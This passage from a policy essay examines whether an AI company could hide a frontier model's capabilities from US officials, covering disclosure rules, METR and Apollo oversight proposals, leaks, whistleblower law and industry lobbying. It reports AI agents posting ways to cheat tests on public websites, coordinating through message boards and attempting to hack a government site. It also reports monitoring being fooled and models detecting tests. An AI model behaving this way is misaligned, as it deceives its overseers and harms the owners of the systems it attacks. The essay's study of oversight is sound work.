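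In August the administration completed a framework for carrying out the order but did not publish it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates objected on September 9 that a confidential process would give the government priority access to models without public scrutiny. Secrecy may be reasonable for tests of cyberweapons, but it also leaves the public unable to tell whether the framework covers models that companies keep for themselves.

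The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, covers models in training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The findings go to the board committee, not the government. The accord creates no new legal duties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the results private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

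None of these arrangements is known to give federal officials a right to examine a model that a company keeps for its own use. Officials can still ask, and a company that wants federal contracts has good reason to agree. They would also learn something from a flat refusal. But premise 4 concerns a company with something to hide, which could agree to the request and provide its second-best model while concealing its best.

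### How far outsiders can check what they are told

METR has seen more of these internal models than any federal law entitles officials to see. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about their use. The models could do weeks of expert software work when the results were easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. This is some evidence against premise 2, though it comes from models the companies have since replaced.

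One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they read an AI's reasoning. A regulator who receives only summaries could not discover the weakness or this caveat.

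METR had much less access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. The report covers unreleased models, including one that Anthropic calls only Model 2. In mid-July, Model 2 was the company's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5, whose safety documentation Anthropic had published in June. Anthropic thus told the public that it had a better model in-house, but it did so under a safety policy that it wrote and can change.

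Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

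The terms improved for METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing. Anthropic still had some influence over the questions. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

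In October Anthropic also began to give METR staff the same access to internal systems as its own employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, though a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

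Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but the charge that METR lacks independence is harder to fully support, because METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including the one about the company's early warning threshold. The arrangement can inform officials while Anthropic wants them to be informed, but premise 4 concerns the case where Anthropic does not want that.

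Securities law adds a source of information that a company cannot withdraw as easily. Anthropic filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended it on November 2. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in such a document, so it carries more legal weight than a blog post. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic told investors in the filing that it was considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions as AI takes over more research, but did not name the decisions. The filings are written for investors, so they have to cover what affects the value of the shares, and the commission's staff review them for adequate disclosure, not to find out what a model can do.

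### Apollo's proposal for reporting on automated research

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want CAISSI to write a common standard for reporting "handoff", their term for the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. Companies would report confidentially to the government, in the documents that state laws already require, or both. Independent examiners or government assessors would check the reports.

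Some of the proposed measures concern how well people still review the agents' work. The paper estimates that people look at no more than about one in a million records of agent activity on Anthropic's main internal platform. Companies would plant flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, and report what share got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security officials do something similar when they project images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The paper concedes that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

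Companies would also report how long it takes to stop an agent that misbehaves. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 reviews a week, reviewing 5,000 flagged records would take nearly two years, though the company could presumably work faster in an emergency. Under the proposal, officials would treat a sudden rise in these delays as a sign that they may need to step in.

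The other measures concern who makes the decisions. Companies would report the level of automation for each kind of research task, since a company-wide average can hide a line of research that AI leads from start to finish. They would disclose how much computing power agents can use without approval, which decisions only people may make, and any case in which an agent made one anyway. They would also test whether the people in charge reject bad proposals planted among the agents' suggestions.

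These figures would give officials early warning that premise 1 was coming true, but would reveal much less about what the resulting models can do. Apollo designed the standard to prevent loss of control, which a company has its own reasons to avoid and so to measure honestly. But a company that meant to mislead the government could plant flaws that were easy to find, so the proposal would be of little use against it without the independent examiners.

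Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that bear more directly on premise 4. Companies would report how their internal models score on tests of AI research, where those models are well ahead of the public ones, and what share of computing power they use. Companies would report new scores with every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Companies have reasonable objections to this. A rival could learn of a company's new training run months early, or see that the company had shifted its computing power to internal research and hurry to do the same. The tests are also expensive and hard to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies could give the details to regulators in confidence and publish only summaries, and that developers already run many of these tests for public releases. Confidential reporting answers the first objection only if regulators can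 keep the details secret, including from foreign spies, who would have another place to look for them.

Kwon and Casper also point out that, under this kind of reporting, companies might train their models to get the scores they want, and the agency would need enough experts to understand what it received. The choice of tests is also a problem for premise 4. Charnock and colleagues want companies to test persuasion, among other abilities, but neither they nor Apollo proposes a test of legal or political strategy, and it is not clear that anyone has a good one.

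## Whether a company could keep a capability secret

The gaps in disclosure law would matter less if secrets got out anyway, as several did in 2026. A misconfigured website exposed one unreleased model, and AI agents revealed another company's internal experiments by posting messages on public web pages. But premise 4 is mostly about other things a company might hide, which leave fewer traces.

### Existence, ability and use

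A company might conceal that a model exists, how capable it is, or what people inside the company use it for. The model's existence is the hardest of these to conceal for long, because building a frontier model takes many people months of work in large data centers, and the company then has to prepare contracts, safety documents and publicity for it.

Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for 30 days before the public learned of it, though some early-access customers already had it by then. Staff began using an early version on February 24, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed on March 26 that the model existed because it had accidentally left a draft announcement and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities, as Nolan (2026)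 reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*.

Knowing that a new model exists is also least useful to an official. Everyone assumes that a frontier company is working on a successor to its current model, so learning the successor's name adds little.

A model's abilities are easier to conceal, because they show only when someone uses or tests it. A company can keep its test results to itself or never run the tests. It may also not know what its model can do, so an executive who says "we never tested for that" may be telling the truth.

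The easiest thing for a company to conceal is how it uses its models. A request to find the weak points in a draft law runs on the same chips as a request to fix a bug, and a handful of executives could make it without telling anyone else. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what kinds of tasks their internal models do, how many employees have access to them, and how senior those employees are. If the executives answered honestly, these disclosures could reveal that only a few of them had access to a model.

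On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos and published much of what it could do, but did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of organizations access so that they could repair their software before other models caught up. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

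It would have been hard to keep the AI's ability to find software flaws secret and still get those flaws fixed. Software makers can't repair flaws they don't know about, and thousands of reports from one company would have made them wonder how it was finding so many. Political advice doesn't have this drawback, because a company can act on a clever legal argument without revealing that an AI thought of it.

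### Employees who talk

Employees can reveal all three kinds of secret, but those who spoke publicly in the autumn of 2026 mainly described danger and bad habits. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 and made that accusation. He also wrote that senior people express fears in private that they tone down for the press. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger.

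In October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. In an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson repeated that the culture was broken. An official could reasonably conclude from such statements that the companies deserved a closer look, but would still not know which model to ask about.

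People who speak anonymously can be more specific, but they take some risk of losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). It had fired two others for alleged leaking in 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Leaving can also be expensive, as it was for Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

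High turnover makes secrets harder to keep. Robinson wrote that three and a half years at OpenAI had made him one of its longest-serving employees. People constantly leave a company like that, many of them for rivals, and they know what it had when they left. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly when research is moving fast.

Automation could make leaks from employees much less likely, because fewer people would need to know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any month, an invented figure. If 100 people know, the secret has about a 22% chance of lasting three months. If ten people know, the chance is 86%, though it falls to 30% over two years. Those ten would probably also be executives and close allies, who have the most to lose by talking.

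This arithmetic assumes that people decide independently whether to speak out, which they don't. Three Anthropic researchers spoke out on the same night in September, and one person's courage probably made it easier for the others. The company would also need accountants and data-center technicians, who could notice that something large was running without knowing its purpose. AI agents leave detailed logs, and an investigator who obtained them could learn more than any engineer remembers, but would first need a reason to request them.

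### Protection for whistleblowers

American law protects some of the employees who might give investigators that reason. California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company. A lobbyist who noticed where the company's political advice came from would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Federal securities law protects people who report that a company is deceiving its investors.

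No federal statute deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Under the bill, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone the company punished for it could win back the job and double the lost pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains. Supporters say that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from coming forward, and 22 groups wrote in favor of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. By June 2026 the bill had not left committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

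Even this bill might not protect an employee who revealed that their company had a model brilliant at political strategy, the kind of secret that matters most here. The bill protects reports of AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations, and having such a model is not obviously either. The employee would therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a professional one.

### What suppliers, rivals and spies can learn

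Investors and business partners sometimes know more about a company's models than the government does. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and was a Glasswing partner. In June 2026, Amazon researchers said they had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released more widely. Their report prompted government concern about the model, although Anthropic disputed the report's significance, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Partners can reveal weaknesses and abilities that a company would rather play down, but only in models that it lets them use.

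A company that wants investors' money also has a strong reason to boast about its best models. If it hid them, it would lose funding and customers that it needs, at least until it is rich enough to manage without them.

Rivals watch one another closely and can draw conclusions from small signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Silence would be a weaker clue today because frontier companies already publish little of their most valuable research. A rival might instead notice that a competitor had stopped hiring researchers but was improving faster than ever. The rival would have good reason to tell the government, but also a reason to exaggerate. Some rivals don't have to guess. For example, Anthropic (2026) named Google, a direct competitor,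 among the first Glasswing partners.

Heavy electricity use is hard to hide because it requires power lines, permits and often generators. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed xAI's data center in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, though the company had applied for a permit for 15. Manufacturers and cloud companies can also see chip purchases. Power and chips limit how many copies of a model a company can run, so knowing these figures would help an official dismiss an exaggerated claim.

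Power use shows the scale of a company's computing but not the abilities of its models. The same power could be used to answer customers' questions, train a disappointing model or draft a legal strategy. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, electricity use would barely change during the months when officials most needed a warning. A better clue is the share of computing power that goes to running internal models. Outsiders can't work out this share from power use, but Charnock and colleagues want companies to report it. Models often do better with more computing power at the time of use, so a large share could indicate abilities well beyond what the training run would suggest.

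An intelligence agency that got inside a company's systems could learn all three kinds of secret. American agencies face legal limits on spying at home, and generally need a court order to target an American company's communications. Foreign agencies ignore such limits, so the Chinese government might find out about an American model before the American government did. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos by the summer of 2026, Nextgov reports, so it could study that model directly, but using it would not reveal what else the company had.

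### When AI agents give the secret away

OpenAI's agents left public evidence of behavior that its employees had been keeping secret. On May 24, 2026, the agents began posting on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, where they shared ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on June 21, and the posting stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Independent researchers published the story on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day, eleven weeks after its apparent visit to the site.

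*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI initially kept quiet about its agents' posts on the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to stay quiet, and did not say when it had learned of the posts. After the Hugging Face attack in July, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. No American law required it to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived.

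OpenAI explained that it had treated misbehavior by its models as a research matter, to be discussed in publications, and had no standard for reporting it as an incident. This may be sincere, since Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI staff had openly told a security conference that the models in the Hugging Face attack worked together through message boards. And according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, one OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board as early as May without understanding what it meant. A government can hardly rely on a company to report something if the company has missed its importance.

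Once outsiders knew what to look for, they quickly found more of the agents' activity. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported on September 10 that six independent investigations had traced the agents to more than ten additional websites. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to explain by September 24 when it learned of the activity and why it had not disclosed it.

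On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites. They had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, as Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Transluce also saw activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. The Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases. The public learned about this activity from OpenAI and a small research lab, even though the government owned the websites.

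An incident like this shows how models behave and some of what they can do, in this case cheat, coordinate and look for security holes. The company can still limit what outsiders learn next. OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to about one week of events and a few days in its offices. The wiki was discovered because the agents disobeyed and left thousands of messages in public. An obedient AI that privately advised three executives would have left nothing on the web to find.

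### How Volkswagen's deception came out

Volkswagen deceived regulators for about seven years. Its diesel cars for the American model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Because the cars passed every time, more frequent testing of the same kind would not have exposed the deception.

The discovery was partly luck. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council hoped to show Europeans that American diesels were clean. Instead, one of the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software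 update that December. California regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the next year's models. Volkswagen confessed on September 3, 2015, and the agency told the public on September 18.

In its American guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had begun designing the software in 2006. The people who knew kept it from regulators for about nine years. The case suggests that officials should not rely too much on staff to talk, and that they need measurements outside the official test. Even honest AI developers face a similar problem with testing, because models can often detect when they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this was now a daily part of working with models.

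A capability hidden in an internal model would be harder to expose than Volkswagen's emissions cheating was. The engineers in West Virginia needed only portable equipment and a car that anyone could rent or borrow, whereas outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps for itself.

### How long the secret must last

A company could probably keep a capability secret for a few weeks. The public did not know about Mythos for a month even though Anthropic was careless, and publishing a model's weights would take far less time than that. If a plan took months, such as getting an unnoticed exemption into a bill, the company would probably fail to hide that it had a new model but could well hide what it was using the model for. OpenAI kept the wiki quiet for eleven weeks while a number of employees knew. During an intelligence explosion, eleven weeks could bring as much progress as years ordinarily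 would.

Hiding a frontier model for years looks much less likely. Too many people who knew about it would leave the company, and suppliers would see machines running without a product to explain them. The secret would also lose value as others caught up. Less than three months after the Mythos announcement, Nextgov reported that Chinese models anyone can download were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of models from the big American developers. Unless automated research keeps the leader far ahead, officials can learn what a hidden model might do by testing a rival's model of the same strength.

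These cases could make secrecy look harder than it is, because they include only secrets that came out. Officials also need time to react after a secret comes out. Volkswagen confessed sixteen months after the road tests were published, even though regulators had a clear legal limit and a measurement to compare with it. If a company's plan takes a year and the government needs nine months to believe the evidence and act on it, the company has to keep the secret for only the first three months.

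## Lobbying, campaign money and regulatory capture

A company that wants a favorable law needs less secrecy than one that is hiding a model. Premise 5 requires a position that the government cannot or will not undo, and a federal statute is hard to undo because repeal takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. American companies can legally lobby for statutes and fund super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates.

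### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic explanation of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit, because a few firms collect the gains while everyone else shares the costs. For example, a hypothetical rule might cost 100 million households $2 a year each and give the money to one company. No household would spend an evening fighting over $2, but the company would gain $200 million a year. Even if the rule lasted only one year, the company could sensibly pay $20 million to raise the chance of passage by ten percentage points. Stigler expected powerful industries to prefer control over who may enter their market, because a cash subsidy would attract new competitors.

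A rule that a company likes may still be a good rule. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore sets a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture must state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss add that an industry can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by using them against competitors, and that a partly captured rule may still be better than none.

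In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compares fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, whichever party governed, because politicians and journalists relied on the managers' expertise. Managers had less of an advantage on issues voters cared about, such as executive pay. By this account, an AI company benefits when the rules it wants to influence seem technical and dull to voters.

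### What AI developers spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Younger AI companies spent much less, but their budgets grew quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million. Both companies set new records in the second quarter, with $1.97 million and $1.2 million respectively (Quartz, 2026). In that quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, paid 111 lobbyists, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta still led the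 big technology firms in the third quarter, with $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These are tiny sums for companies worth around $1 trillion. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies spend so little on politics if money reliably buys policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the better-funded side won little more often than its opponents. The side that wanted nothing to change did much better. That helps a frontier company more if it only wants to prevent binding federal rules, of which there were hardly any in late 2026, than if it wants Congress to grant it something new.

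### Campaign groups and the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to the industry's political groups ahead of the midterm elections. The donors backed opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

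*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First's nonprofit arm at $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Such a gift can still free other money for campaigning.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also favored regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. On election night Lasher told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). *AI money finds resistance on the campaign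 trail* (Axios, 2026) observed that the industry's spending had also made AI a more visible issue for voters, and on Culpepper's theory business lobbies have less influence over visible issues.

CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. But a win rate is a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

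The general election in November went worse for Leading the Future. Gage sorts the AI groups by what they want and who pays for them:

| Groups | Main donors | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Light rules, one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
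| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

By Gage's figures, Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million over the whole cycle, and the groups that favor regulation spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

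Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, so the results are weak evidence of what the money did. The groups that did best mostly opposed Republicans, who were losing everywhere. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both could be true, since people can care about an issue and still vote for the party they had already chosen. Voters went against data centers in 40 of the 41 ballot measures, where they could decide the issue directly.

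The election probably reduced the industry's influence mainly by making legislators less afraid of it. A super PAC can change how legislators behave without spending anything in their districts, as long as they believe it could end their careers. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the super PAC Leading the Future less from now on. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the group reported no new donations in the third quarter, so its donors may have lost faith before the election. The group still has over $20 million and says it will be back in 2028.

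### The fight over state laws

Most binding American rules on frontier AI are state laws, so Congress could help AI companies most through pre-emption, a federal law that overrides the state ones. Companies would then have one legislature to persuade instead of fifty. If the federal law were weak or unfinished, they might also face no working rules for a while.

Large technology companies failed in their first serious attempt to block state AI laws. According to Issue One, in the second quarter of 2025 they pushed for a provision in President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing those laws for ten years. Eight of the companies spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

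The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and linked it to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. In March the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states powers over matters such as child protection and zoning.

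OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026. The plan proposed what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which Congress would write the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, publish reports and hire outside auditors every year. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, would have to examine the most capable models before release, a stricter rule than the White House's policy of voluntary testing.

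In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the policy analyst Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) objects mainly to the order of events in the plan. Congress could pre-empt state laws at once, but the federal system relies on tests that nobody has yet developed, including measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control. If pre-emption came first, companies could spend years under neither set of rules. CAISI would also lack the power to block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

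Khan also identifies two openings for capture. First, the center would develop its methods with the companies it tests, and because it would keep revising its standards, it would always be open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Second, audits and tests would be a barrier to entry for any start-up that wants to build frontier models. Whether that barrier protects the public or the established companies depends on who pays and how large a developer must be before the rules apply, and OpenAI specified neither. Stigler would have predicted that a powerful industry would ask for such a barrier. Someone worried only about safety might ask for roughly the same thing, so the request alone does not reveal the motive.

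The companies also want different policies. Eight days after OpenAI's plan appeared, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block a model or order it withdrawn. Anthropic also opposes open models, whose weights anyone can download, while Nvidia leads an alliance of companies that supports them. Companies that disagree have a reason to tell officials what their rivals leave out.

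### Rules agreed with the companies

The companies have had more success with the White House than with Congress. The administration shelved an earlier draft of its June 2026 order on frontier models after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation, according to an alert from the consultancy EY. In August, the administration presented the unpublished framework for carrying out the order. A source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said only a handful of companies were present.

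The source also said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", terms that determine which models the framework covers. Open models appear to fall outside it, and some smaller developers fear that customers will then prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. This seems to favor the largest companies. However, under one reported provision, a company's own employees would have only limited access to a model while the government reviews it. Few companies would ask for that, and it would give officials some control over internal deployment, though only for models that a company chooses to submit.

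The voluntary accord of September 29 gave the companies more of what they wanted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, with Brockman representing OpenAI. The companies already followed several of the practices they promised, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

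That could matter more than the promises. If Congress later needs a legal definition of an adequate audit, it may adopt the companies' definition for lack of another. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

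### What AI could add to lobbying

Nothing described so far requires an AI better than a good human lobbyist. Better AI would first increase how much lobbying a company could do. American state legislatures consider more than 100,000 bills a year, and no company reads them all. A company with thousands of spare AI agents could read every bill and amendment on the day it appeared, draft changes in the legislature's own style, and write each member's staff a separate memo about the effects on that member's district.

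Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) argues that lobbyists mostly supply research, drafting and political advice to legislators who already agree with them but are short of staff, rather than changing legislators' minds. If that is right, lobbying consists mostly of cheap expert labor, and a company with the best AI could give its allies far more of it than anyone else could.

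The published tests used models that are primitive by 2026 standards. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of all comments submitted, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. In 2023 John Nay tested whether an OpenAI model could judge if a bill was relevant to a particular company. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for always answering no and 52% for the previous model. Today's models would surely do much better, but Nay's test covered only the first and easiest part of a lobbyist's job.

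In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran the best field experiment. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3. Legislators' offices replied to the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often. This result is less outdated than the other two because it depends partly on how legislators' offices handle their mail. But replying to an email is a courtesy, and the experiment did not measure whether any legislator voted differently.

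Sending an agency a large volume of public comments has a poor record of changing its decisions. When the Federal Communications Commission considered repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. The commission repealed the rules, but its majority had proposed this before most of the comments arrived. Agencies don't count comments like votes, but they do have to answer significant objections. Thousands of distinct and competent technical comments could therefore give a court grounds to strike down a rule, or delay it for months, which might be enough for a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

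An AI model of each legislator would be more useful to a lobbyist than mass letters, but it is harder to show that such a model works. Political scientists can already use past votes to place members of Congress on a left-right scale, and those positions alone correctly classify roughly nine in ten votes in recent Congresses. An AI would have to do better on the remaining tenth, and a lobbyist would also want to know what might change a legislator's vote. There is little public evidence that AI can do this.

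### What cheap drafting cannot buy

Lobbyists need access to officials, and campaign donations can help them get it. In an experiment published in 2016 by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew this. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

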